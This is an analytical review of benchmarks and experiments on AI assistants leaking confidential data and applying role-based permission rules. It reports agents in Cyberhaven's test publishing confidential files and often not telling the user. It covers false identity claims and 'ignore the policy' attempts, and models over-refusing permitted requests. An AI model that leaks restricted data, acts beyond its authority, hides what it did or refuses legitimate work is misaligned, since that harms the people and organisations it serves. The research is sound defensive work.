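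Nine models refused between 0% and 2.1% of these requests when the customer sent a single message. The researchers then added rules that named the three kinds of information and told the model to decline requests for them. The table lists six of the models and their results on two kinds of ordinary customer task under the same prompts.

| Model | Refusals, no rules | Refusals, with rules | Ordinary tasks, no rules | Ordinary tasks, with rules |
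|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The rules worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell to 47.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that confidentiality reduces performance. That holds for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o mini's refusals increased the most, and its performance on ordinary tasks, which was already low, did not fall.

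The paper overstates its first result by calling it "near-zero confidentiality awareness". The judging model counted only clear refusals on grounds of privacy or confidentiality. An agent that searched for another customer's order, failed to find it and said so would count as unaware, although it revealed nothing. Such failures were probably common, because these models got most of their ordinary tasks wrong. The test shows that the models almost never declined, but it didn't measure how often a customer got the secret.

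The agent is also a confused deputy, since it could search records that the customer had no right to see. In a real company, the first fix would be to restrict the agent's access. The test shows that without this restriction, the model's judgement adds little protection.

### Two assistants in conversation

*Loose Lips* extends *CIMemories*, the test in which models wrote messages for fictional people using stored facts about them, to conversations between two assistants. Each assistant represents one person, such as a tenant or a landlord, and has only that person's facts. Pairing ten people with one another across 49 situations gives 4,410 conversations. Sharma and colleagues used seven small and medium-sized open models as the assistant that starts the conversation, and measured how many facts each gave away about the person it represented.

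Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model passed on, and leakage is the share of inappropriate facts that it passed on. The figures are averages over six-turn conversations.

| Model starting the conversation | Completeness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
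| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 40.5% | 4.0% |

The two measures rise almost in step. Size doesn't explain this, because the smallest Qwen models, with four billion parameters, leaked the most. Reasoning was associated with slightly more leakage in both pairs but with less for GPT-5 in *CI-Work*, so it isn't yet clear whether reasoning helps in general. The smallest reasoning model leaked more in longer conversations, rising from about 1.6% after one turn to about 5% after six, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1% throughout.

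The researchers also changed the instructions. In one prompt, they told the models that accomplishing the task was of the utmost importance and that they must share every necessary fact but no private information. Leakage still rose by 39%, and completeness rose by 17%.

Another prompt explained contextual integrity and asked the models to consider the sender, the recipient and the task. The paper reports that this cut leakage by about 61% on average with practically no loss of completeness. That average is hard to reconcile with the paper's separate figures for three of the models. Leakage fell by 43% in one and 16% in another, and rose slightly in the third, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a prompt that reduces leakage without reducing capability is evidence against Sharma and colleagues' description of the link between the two as "a structural feature of current agentic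 systems".

### Publishing a report

The highest leakage rate comes from an experiment by Cyberhaven, a data security company, described in Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Five models, acting as agents in a simulated marketing department, had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read the relevant internal documents, which included customer data and board papers marked confidential. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two in 30 of 40. In 16 runs, the open-weight models published entire confidential files.

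The agents could ask a simulated user for approval, but the user always told them to use their own judgement. In 54 of the 87 disclosures, the agent published before the user had answered. In 69, it never mentioned the sensitive material to the user, and a human approval step is of little use when the agent leaves that out.

The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway. Better information, such as a label, would help an assistant that doesn't realise a board paper is secret, but these agents had the label and seem to have given more weight to finishing the report.

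Cyberhaven (2026) launched a security product for AI agents in the same month, so it benefits commercially from alarming results, although the experiment did not include that product. People reviewed 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. The disclosures therefore appear real, but all 100 runs used the same imaginary company and the same task. Because that task ended in publication, any mistake became public, and an assistant answering one analyst would need a different test.

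### More recent models

Most of the models in these tests are a year or more old, and newer ones appear to do better. UKP Lab, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, tested agents in simulated office apps, where they had to share some facts from mixed content and withhold others. It rated only Claude Opus 4.7 as both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time, which would often make it useless to an employee.

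*Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes joint tests by Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart. None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe across all scenarios. Agents that completed a task often opened information they didn't need or shared information with the wrong recipient, even though the institutes gave them written guidelines on handling data where suitable.

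*InferPriv* tested the most recent models with published results, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. When told to protect privacy, these models hardly ever stated the user's secret outright, though their messages often hinted at it. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-5's 11% leak rate in office messages, but the result does suggest that models are becoming less likely to state a secret outright, at least when the prompt mentions privacy.

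### Whether helpfulness causes the leaks

If rewarding complete answers makes models leak, models that convey more should also leak more. *CI-Work* finds a correlation of r = 0.40 between conveyance and leakage over 45 combinations of model and direction, so differences in conveyance account for about 16% of the variation in leakage (r² = 0.16).

Even the correlation between conveyance and leakage depends on two models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Without them, it falls to about 0.1, recalculated from the published rates. These two models conveyed the least and leaked the least. They may have withheld sensitive facts, or they may just have done the task badly. A model that fails to find or use half of the relevant facts will also miss many of the sensitive ones. In that case, general ability raises both conveyance and leakage, which can explain the correlation without a tendency to please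 the user.

A model doesn't have to leak sensitive information to answer fully. In messages to external parties, GPT-4.1 conveyed 99.5% of the needed facts and leaked 2.4% of the sensitive ones. In diagonal messages, Grok-3 conveyed 97.7% of the needed facts and leaked 34.5% of the sensitive ones.

The prompt experiments are better evidence of a cause, because the same model does the same tasks and only the instruction changes. GPT-5 leaked more when asked to be thorough, and the models in *Loose Lips* leaked more when told that the task must succeed. Pressing a model for a complete answer therefore causes some leaks. But this isn't a simple trade-off between secrecy and usefulness, because GPT-5 under pressure also conveyed less of the information the task needed.

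These experiments don't show that training for helpfulness causes the leaks, because they changed the models' instructions but not their training. A direct test would train two copies of one model, reward only one of them for complete answers, and compare how much they leak when they convey the same amount of information. The closest result so far comes from Qiao and colleagues, who trained a model on answers that omitted the restricted conclusion. It leaked less often and still completed nearly all of its tasks, so different training can reduce leaks with little loss of usefulness, though most of the leaks remained in that test.

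## Whether models can apply permission rules they are given

*CI-Work* and similar tests found that models often misjudge what is confidential when nobody has told them. An assistant's builders can make the task easier by stating in the prompt who is asking and what that person may see. For the analyst, the prompt might include, "The requester is an analyst. Only directors may read documents marked 'Board'." The model then has to answer in full, answer in part or refuse.

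Relying on the model to apply permission rules is a weaker safeguard than a permission filter, because the restricted text is already in the prompt. A company might still want it for documents that mix open and restricted facts. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of a personnel document that contains both office addresses and performance reports. Filtering out the whole document loses the addresses, and letting it through exposes every report to managers who are allowed to read only some of them.

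### Counting the two errors

An assistant's false permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that it answers, and its over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that it refuses. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the difference between them. Suppose three assistants each receive 80 permitted and 20 forbidden requests:

| Assistant | Permitted: answered | Permitted: refused | Forbidden: answered | Forbidden: refused | Accuracy |
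|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Cautious | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Erratic | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |

The assistant that answers everything has a false permit rate of 100%, and the cautious one has a rate of 0% but refuses a quarter of the permitted requests. Accuracy is even less informative when forbidden requests are rare. If only one request in 100 is forbidden, the assistant that answers everything is 99% accurate.

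A test can pair requests to avoid rewarding an assistant that always answers or always refuses. *SudoBench* (2026) includes pairs with the same question, tool and file but different callers, where the model should act for one caller and refuse the other. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) has a reviewing model judge one operation under contrasting permissions. An assistant that always gives the same response scores zero if a pair counts only when both decisions are right.

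### Several rules at once

OrgAccess, a test from May 2025, gives a model a job role, a set of permissions and a request. The model must choose full access, partial access or rejection. The 40 types of permission, chosen with a panel of practitioners, include limits on location, spending and contract length. Of the test's 70,000 items, 40,000 involve one permission, 10,000 involve three and 20,000 involve five.

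Several permissions are harder to apply than one because they interact. Suppose a regional manager may read sales reports, but only for France and Spain and only until 30 June. In May the manager asks for the reports on France, Spain and Italy. The assistant should grant partial access, providing the French and Spanish reports and withholding the Italian one. If the manager makes the same request on 1 July, the assistant should reject all of it, although the rule about countries has not changed. The model has to find every rule that applies, compare each with the request, and work out which one decides the outcome.

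The best of ten open-weight models, Mistral Small 3.1, made the right decision on 66% of items with one permission, 49% with three and 22% with five. The published results for larger models are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high F1 score for rejection means that the model rejected most of the requests it should have rejected and few others. Across the three decisions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 to 0.86 with one permission and 0.25 to 0.27 with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 to 0.81 with one permission and 0.24 to 0.28 with five.

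The results for five permissions are suspiciously low. OrgAccess was meant to balance the three decisions, and if they are equally common, a model choosing at random would be right a third of the time. A score of 22% therefore suggests that the model systematically disagreed with the answer key or often failed to give a usable decision.

Errors in the answer key may explain some of the wrong answers. Two of the published examples combine a permitted request with a forbidden one, but the key expects partial access in one and rejection in the other. In another example, the key lists partial access as the correct decision, but according to its own explanation the system must reject the request. Mistral Small 3.1 also wrote most of the test items, which may have helped it rank first among the ten models. The drop in scores from one permission to three is better evidence that models have difficulty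 with interacting rules, because the stronger models still score well above chance in that comparison.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reuses prompts from OrgAccess in a comparison of prompting, separate checking and fine-tuning.

### One simple rule about colleagues' records

Access Denied Inc, the test by Fazlija and colleagues, uses a much simpler rule. Only an employee, their supervisor and the HR department may see that employee's record. The researchers generated a fictional company of 45,233 employees and asked each model 10,500 questions about names, ages, salaries, departments, supervisors and marital status. Each prompt contained the rule, the user's identity, the record in question and five other employees' records. The model had to reply with only the requested fact or a fixed refusal sentence.

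Half of the questions were permitted, including a set from supervisors about their own staff. The researchers call the forbidden half "malicious", but most are ordinary questions such as "How old is [colleague's name]?" By that definition, the analyst's honest question would be malicious too. The forbidden half also includes a set in which the user falsely claims to be someone else.

A reply gets a grade of 1 if it is correct, 2 if it is badly formatted or contains made-up information, and 3 if the model made the wrong decision about access. The table shows results for all seven models. The leak rates include cases with false claims of identity.

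| Model | Permitted questions answered correctly | Permitted questions refused | Forbidden questions that leaked | False claims of identity refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 3.1% | 33.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 19.2% | 16.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 2.0% | 74.7% | 45.3% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 94.6% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 13.6% |
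| Phi-4 14B | 84.3% | 6.6% | 47.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1% | 28.9% | 71.5% | 3.7% |

Grade 3 covers both leaks and over-refusals, so it hides the same difference that accuracy does. GPT-4o mini received it for 18.1% of all questions and Grok-2 for 18.3%. GPT-4o mini's Grade 3 answers were split almost evenly between the two errors, whereas nearly all of Grok-2's were leaks. GPT-4o mini also leaked less partly because it gave badly formatted or invented answers to almost half of the forbidden questions, which is not a reliable safeguard.

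Some models had trouble with permissions that depend on a relationship. GPT-4o answered 59.3% of supervisors' questions about their staff correctly, well below its result for permitted questions overall. To answer these, it had to match the user's name to the "supervisor" entry in another person's record.

In tests by Fazlija and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was right on 97.4% of the ordinary questions about salaries but only 50.3% of those about departments, and GPT-4o was right on 99.9% and 61.2%. If each type of question was split evenly between permitted and forbidden requests, as the totals suggest, both models almost always protected salaries. They seem to have relied more on a general idea of what is private than on the rule in the prompt, which restricted a colleague's department as strictly as a salary. This differs from the paper's conclusion that Llama 3.3 gives out the facts regardless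 of who is asking. It would matter for the reorganisation plan, because companies often restrict facts that look harmless, such as a date or a room booking.

### A claimed identity that the model cannot check

In the false claims, the user typed something like "Hi, I am [name]. What is my salary?" Some versions copied the format of the line the software used to identify the user. GPT-4o refused only 44.5% of these requests, despite its nearly perfect score on ordinary salary questions. It evidently treated salaries as sensitive but often accepted the false name.

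The prompt gave the model two conflicting statements about the user's identity. The model has only text to judge by, so it must choose which statement to trust. The company's sign-in system has already identified the user, so the software can pass that identity to the model in a part of the input that the user cannot edit. *SudoBench* does something similar by adding a line that names the sender and states whether the system has authenticated them.

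Telling a model which users have authority can make it much less likely to follow unauthorised instructions. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of models that assess job applicants, an unauthorised user told the model to drop a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt did not show where the instruction came from. Compliance fell to 6%, still a high failure rate for access control, when the prompt either banned all such changes or stated which roles could make them. It fell further when the prompt also marked the user's text as a request.

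Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, repeated the Access Denied Inc test with a new set of invented employees and newer, small models. GPT-5 nano answered 98.8% of permitted questions correctly but refused only 50.6% of forbidden ones. It refused 1.9% of requests that relied on a false claim of identity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite refused 0.8%. Small models had therefore become better at finding the right fact but still didn't reliably withhold it from people who weren't allowed to see it. The test doesn't show how the developers' largest models would perform, because it included none of them.

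### Restricted columns in a database

Many companies keep their records in databases, which an assistant can search by translating an employee's question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) added permission rules to three existing tests of this skill, Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. A language model generated plausible job roles for each of 53 databases and specified which columns each role could read or change. Four reviewers checked the roles, and at least three had to approve each set. Pairing the roles with questions gave 21,502 test items.

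Software determines the right decision for each item. It lists the columns and operations that the reference query needs, and the request is permitted if the role has permission for all of them:

needed(question) ⊆ allowed(role)

For example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. The analyst is allowed to read the sales table but not the column that records each employee's department. Answering the question requires that column, so the model should refuse.

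Fei and colleagues count a violation when the model writes a query when it should have refused, or answers a permitted request with a query that uses a forbidden column. The table gives violations, then over-refusals, each as a percentage of all requests. About 47% of requests were forbidden in Spider, 65% in BIRD and 76% in LiveSQLBench.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
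| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |

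On Spider and BIRD, Snowflake-R1-7B, a model specialised in SQL, violated the rules about as often as requests were forbidden, so it refused almost nothing. GPT-5 violated the rules on 10.5% of all BIRD requests, which corresponds to as much as 16% of the forbidden ones. On LiveSQLBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest violations but refused about a third of the requests it should have answered (8.6 out of 24).

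The study also compares each model's accuracy without restrictions to the share of permitted requests for which it wrote a correct query that obeyed the rules. On Spider, GPT-4o mini lost the most, falling from 74.8% to 60.1%, largely because it refused about a fifth of the permitted requests. GPT-5 fell from 74.4% to 67.6%. Snowflake-R1-7B lost less than two points, because a model that ignores the rules loses little on a score that counts only permitted requests. Fei and colleagues warn that the two percentages aren't directly comparable, as they cover different sets of requests. On BIRD, most models scored higher with restrictions, probably because the roles permitted more of the easy questions.

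Reasoning seems to have helped DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning version had far fewer violations than its coding version on all three tests. But Snowflake-R1-7B, a reasoning model trained to write correct SQL, was no safer than the Qwen model it was built on, so training a model to reason about SQL evidently doesn't ensure that it will consider whether to write a query.

### What counts as a violation

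Some violations in this test are not leaks. Of GPT-5 mini's roughly 194 violations in each run of BIRD, only about 69 used a real column that was off limits. About 126 used only columns that the role could read. For example, the sales analyst might ask about sales by department and receive a table of sales by region. The table reveals nothing forbidden, but it can mislead an analyst who doesn't notice that it answers a different question.

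In a properly configured system, the database would reject those 69 queries. Fei and colleagues say that the database should keep enforcing the rules, and that their test measures whether the model can produce something useful within them. A forbidden query becomes a leak if the assistant acts as a confused deputy, running the query through an account with more authority than the employee has.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. When the prompt described only the columns that the role could use, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's violations on BIRD fell from 49.9% to 40.1%, while GPT-5 mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5 mini more often guessed the names of hidden columns or answered a different question with the columns it could see. If the prompt omits the column that records departments, for example, the model has less reason to realise that a question about departments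 is forbidden. Hiding columns still protects their contents if the database enforces the rules, but the model also needs a clear instruction to say so when it lacks the data for an answer.

The study reports more violations on harder questions. On BIRD, GPT-5's rate rises from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the most difficult. However, harder questions usually need more columns, so the roles forbid more of these questions. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B never refused, so its violation rates of 61% on simple questions and 81% on the most difficult show roughly how many requests were forbidden. As a share of forbidden requests, GPT-5's violations rise only from about 15% to 16%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from about 12% to 10%. For these two models, difficulty itself seems to matter much less than the published rates suggest.

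Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Fei and colleagues gave models between two and six examples, half permitted and half forbidden. Gemma 3 27B improved slightly, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder got worse, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

The test also leaves out deduction. If a role may read hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries, multiplying the two permitted columns gives away the restricted one without breaking any rule. Fazlija and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that refusals cannot remove this type of advantage. They measure it as

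advantage = (p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

where G is the number of possible answers and p is the chance of guessing the right one. With four salary bands, a blind guess is right 25% of the time and has an advantage of 0. If job titles alone let someone guess the band correctly 70% of the time, the advantage is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6, even if the model refuses every question about pay.

### Evidence from later in 2026

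Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three tests, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok-2 are several generations old. Results from late 2026 suggest that models can now apply a short, explicit rule much more reliably.

*Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) tested AI systems on whether to allow the use of a person's licensed likeness, block it or request verification. They wrongly allowed 13 of 689 requests (1.9%) and wrongly blocked 2 of 174 (1.1%). In one experiment they allowed none of 540 requests that lacked valid authorisation. The systems differed mainly in how they handled missing or unverified authorisation, as some tended to block the request and others to ask for proof. Asking for proof would suit the manager the directors forgot to add to the plan's list of readers, provided that software checks the proof. But deciding whether someone has consented is simpler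 than combining five office permissions, so this result doesn't overturn the findings on interacting rules.

Newer models still make many mistakes when they write the rules themselves. In *RAISE* (2026), a study of models that write access policies, GPT-6 Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks for granting too much access and 20.3% of the checks for granting too little. Claude Opus 5's failed 39.6% and 12.4%. A company that has a model draft its permission rules therefore needs to check them for excessive access before using them in an assistant or filter.

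## Training a model to answer according to the requester's role

Most models tested on permission rules were given the rules only in the prompt. Fine-tuning can instead train a model on thousands of correct decisions before deployment. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this made small models much better at refusing requests like those in their training data, but the gains were often smaller on unfamiliar databases and questions.

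### One question, two roles

Suppose a company wants its assistant to discuss a reorganisation with directors but not with analysts. Its training data would include the question "Which teams will close?" twice. The correct reply is a list of teams when the role is "director" and a refusal when the role is "analyst". The examples are otherwise identical, so the model can get both right only by using the role. If the data paired each question with only one role, the model could learn which topics lead to refusals and ignore the role.

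For each example, the training software measures how much probability the model gave to the correct reply:

loss = −Σ log P(next word of the reply | role, rules, question, reply so far)

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is a total of penalties for the words in each example reply. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word at 0.1 adds 2.3. The words of the role and the question don't count, so the model learns to respond to them rather than to write them. The mix of answers and refusals in the examples also matters, because if nine in ten ended in a refusal, a model that refused everybody would be right 90% of the time.

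### A prompt, a checker and a trained model

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (October 2025) compared fine-tuning with two designs that need no training. They added permissions to 153 databases from Spider and 80 from BIRD, two of the collections that Fei and colleagues later used to test whether models respect restricted columns. Each database has four roles. One can read everything, another only some of the tables, another every table but only certain columns, and the most restricted only a little harmless data. A program labels each request permitted or forbidden by comparing the data the question needs with the role's permissions.

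In the simplest design, a model receives the requester's role, permissions and question in one prompt, and writes either a database query or "Access Denied". In the second, a model writes the query without considering permissions, and a separate checker lists the tables and columns the query uses and decides whether to allow it. The third design uses versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned on examples from Spider, about half of them refusals.

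They scored the designs by refusal F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden requests that it refused).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives refusal F1, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Model | Spider: one prompt | Spider: checker | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one prompt | BIRD: checker | BIRD: fine-tuned |
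|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | not tested | 0.701 | 0.852 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.832 | 0.883 | not tested | 0.757 | 0.851 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuned Mistral had the best result on Spider, where it let through only 7% of forbidden requests. That test used questions and combinations of database and role that it had not seen in training. On BIRD, which was not used in training, it let through 19% of forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. Its F1 of 0.663 on BIRD is worse than it sounds, because an assistant that refused every request would score 0.57 if 40% of requests were forbidden (a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1).

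The checker seems to work far better on unfamiliar databases, but GPT-4o mini did the checking for all four models. When Mistral checked its own queries on BIRD, it scored 0.654, slightly below fine-tuned Mistral. Much of the checker's advantage therefore came from using a more capable model rather than from dividing the work in two. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, as the score for GPT-4o mini with a checker on Spider fell from 0.877 to 0.798 without it.

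Training did not make Mistral less useful to people with permission. On Spider, 75.6% of the trained model's queries returned the right result, compared with at most 31% for untrained Mistral in either of the other designs. On BIRD, the figures were 34% and 12%. Small models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. Software could prevent this by discarding everything after the refusal.

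All three designs performed worse with long policies. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, with the short ones averaging about 2,700 characters and the long ones about 22,700. From the short policies to the long ones, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 with a single prompt, from 0.90 to 0.69 with a checker, and from 0.77 to 0.55 after fine-tuning.

The paper also reports false permit rates on long policies of 33% with the checker and 40% after fine-tuning, but these are doubtful. The checker's recall on the same policies was 0.974, so it let through only 2.6% of forbidden requests. For the two untrained designs, the published rates are much closer to the share of all requests that were wrongly refused. The fine-tuned model's F1 (0.548) is higher than both its precision (0.450) and its recall (0.475), which is impossible, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The decline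 with policy length is credible, but the paper doesn't establish how many extra leaks it caused.

A more basic objection to training a model for this job is that a company could use an ordinary program as the checker instead. The correct answers came from a program that compares columns with permissions, and a similar program would not get worse as policies grew longer.

### Learning what each role may ask

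*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder setup than the database prompts, which spelled out the permissions. Here the model is given only a role and a question, and has to learn from examples what each role may ask.

The researchers invented two companies with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises the other 19 people directly. In the other, four department managers sit between the chief executive and the remaining staff. For each question, the researchers found the lowest role allowed to ask it and wrote four training examples. In two of them, that role and its immediate superior each receive an answer. The other two are refusals, one to a subordinate or someone in another branch and one to a role that does not exist in the company.

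GPT-4.1 mini wrote some of the questions to suit the roles. The others were general-knowledge questions that the researchers grouped by topic and assigned to roles. For example, the chief executive may learn the name of Amsterdam's largest railway station, but the personnel manager may not. A model can't infer such a rule from general norms about privacy.

The table shows how often six fine-tuned models refused forbidden requests when they also had to write the answers to permitted ones.

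| Role attached to the request | General-knowledge questions | Questions written for the roles |
|---|---|---|
| A role that does not exist in the company | 97–100% | 76–96% |
| A real role without permission | 66–76% | 50–70% |
| A malformed role, such as "1..2" for "1.2" | 56–67% | 40–62% |

The models handled non-existent roles well because training always paired them with refusals. Their poor results for malformed roles matter less in practice, since a sign-in system has a fixed list of roles and software can reject anything else before the model reads it. When the role was real but lacked permission, like the analyst's, the models answered between a quarter and a half of the forbidden questions.

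Models that only decided whether to allow a request usually did better than those that also wrote an answer. ModernBERT Large, a small classifier trained on the general-knowledge questions, was the most accurate at 90%, but it still allowed 19% of forbidden requests and refused 5% of permitted ones. Including the role in training made no noticeable difference to the quality of written answers. Models trained with roles scored an average of 3.93 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.90 for models trained without them.

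### Gains and losses in one model

Fazlija and colleagues measured how much a model's other abilities decline when it learns to protect records. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 30,897 correct answers from *ACCESS DENIED INC*, their earlier test, which uses records of fictional employees. About three-quarters of these examples included the reasoning that led to the answer. They then generated new fictional employees and asked 10,500 questions about them.

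| Share handled correctly | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Qwen3 14B, before | Qwen3 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 55.3% | 77.0% | 60.3% | 73.7% |
| Permitted questions | 96.0% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Supervisors asking about their staff | 92.4% | 88.7% | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| Forbidden questions | 14.5% | 56.7% | 21.9% | 50.1% |
| False claims of identity | 0.9% | 33.9% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

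After training, the smaller model refused almost four times as many forbidden questions, and these refusals accounted for nearly all of its improvement. It still failed on 43% of the forbidden questions, although the new test used the same rule as the training data. The larger model became noticeably worse at serving supervisors, who depend on an exception to the general ban on seeing colleagues' records.

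Outside the permission test, the added training lowered Qwen3 8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 76.9% to 67.6%. The model lost up to 3.3 points on school mathematics and almost nothing on following instructions. Fazlija and colleagues consider these losses reasonable where security comes first, and suggest switching the added training on only for guarded tasks. That may be difficult in an enterprise assistant, where a user may ask an ordinary planning question and a question about a confidential plan in the same conversation.

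### Making the role harder to overlook

In a long prompt, a one-word role label such as "analyst" can easily fail to affect a model's answer. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) spreads the role signal through the wording of the whole question. In its example, Alice is an expert who may receive any answer, and Bob is a layperson who must not receive answers on restricted topics.

After sign-in, a small model rewrites each question. It can use the 500 most common words for both users, but the researchers split the rest of its vocabulary at random into one half for Alice and one for Bob. When the model rewrites Bob's question, the software subtracts 10 from the score of every word in Alice's half, which divides the odds of choosing such a word by e^10, or about 22,000. Alice's version of a physics question might contain "essential" where Bob's has "necessary". A larger model then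 learns to answer questions in Alice's vocabulary and refuse restricted ones in Bob's.

Bob gains nothing by learning Alice's words, because the software rewrites whatever he types. The rewriting also did little damage to the questions. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 89.2% of the original exam questions and 88.4% to 88.6% of the versions produced by the best rewriting model.

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions, each in two versions. Medical and legal questions stood in for restricted topics. On new questions from the same sources as the training data, plain fine-tuning and the rewriting method both refused Bob every time. Other collections of medical and legal questions separated them:

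| Test | Bob refused: instructions only | Bob refused: plain fine-tuning | Bob refused: rewritten questions | Alice answered: rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 69.6% | 1.0% | 100% | 94.6% |
| MMLU, medicine | 63.6% | 18.4% | 100% | 98.8% |
| LegalBench | 46.8% | 36.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| MMLU, law | 95.2% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 95.8% |

Plain fine-tuning appeared to work perfectly on the familiar medical and legal questions, but it did worse than instructions alone on new collections of questions. Unlike the prompts for the familiar questions, those for the new collections included three worked examples, which may have encouraged the model to answer. When the familiar questions were rewritten, the model tended to refuse when in doubt, which Saha and colleagues describe as failing closed. As a result, it wrongly refused Alice about 15% of the time on LegalBench. A smaller model,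 GPT-4.1 mini, was less reliable and refused Bob on only 63.8% of the MedQA questions.

A company has more than two roles, and each would need its own recognisable vocabulary. Rewriting might also change a project name or document title that the search depends on. Saha and colleagues present the method as an extra layer of security and note that it offers no protection if someone steals Alice's password.

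Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, instead make the model write out a permission check before it answers. The prompt attaches permission labels to the user, the retrieved text and the available tools. The model lists the labels that the request requires, then the labels the user holds, and then its decision. The rule is

required labels ⊆ user's labels

The training data covers users with all the required labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none. Here the loss also includes the written check, because the model must learn to produce it.

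Li and colleagues report that unauthorised requests almost never succeeded, but authorised users got moderately less accurate answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about supplied text was 86.1%, against 89.5% for fine-tuning without permissions. On general-knowledge questions it was 62.9%, against 69.5%. An auditor can read the written check, but once every passage has a label, ordinary software can compare the labels and remove the forbidden passages before they reach the model.

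### What training could guarantee

A trained model still can't check who is asking, so the role has to come from sign-in, not the conversation. Li and colleagues put the user's labels in the system prompt, which employees can't edit. In the experiments by Almheiri and colleagues, software put the role at the start of the employee's message, where an employee could type a similar line. When users claimed to be the chief executive or told the model to ignore the policy, a Llama model made the right decision 70% of the time. Training on examples of such claims raised this to 87%, which means the model still made the wrong decision about one time in eight.

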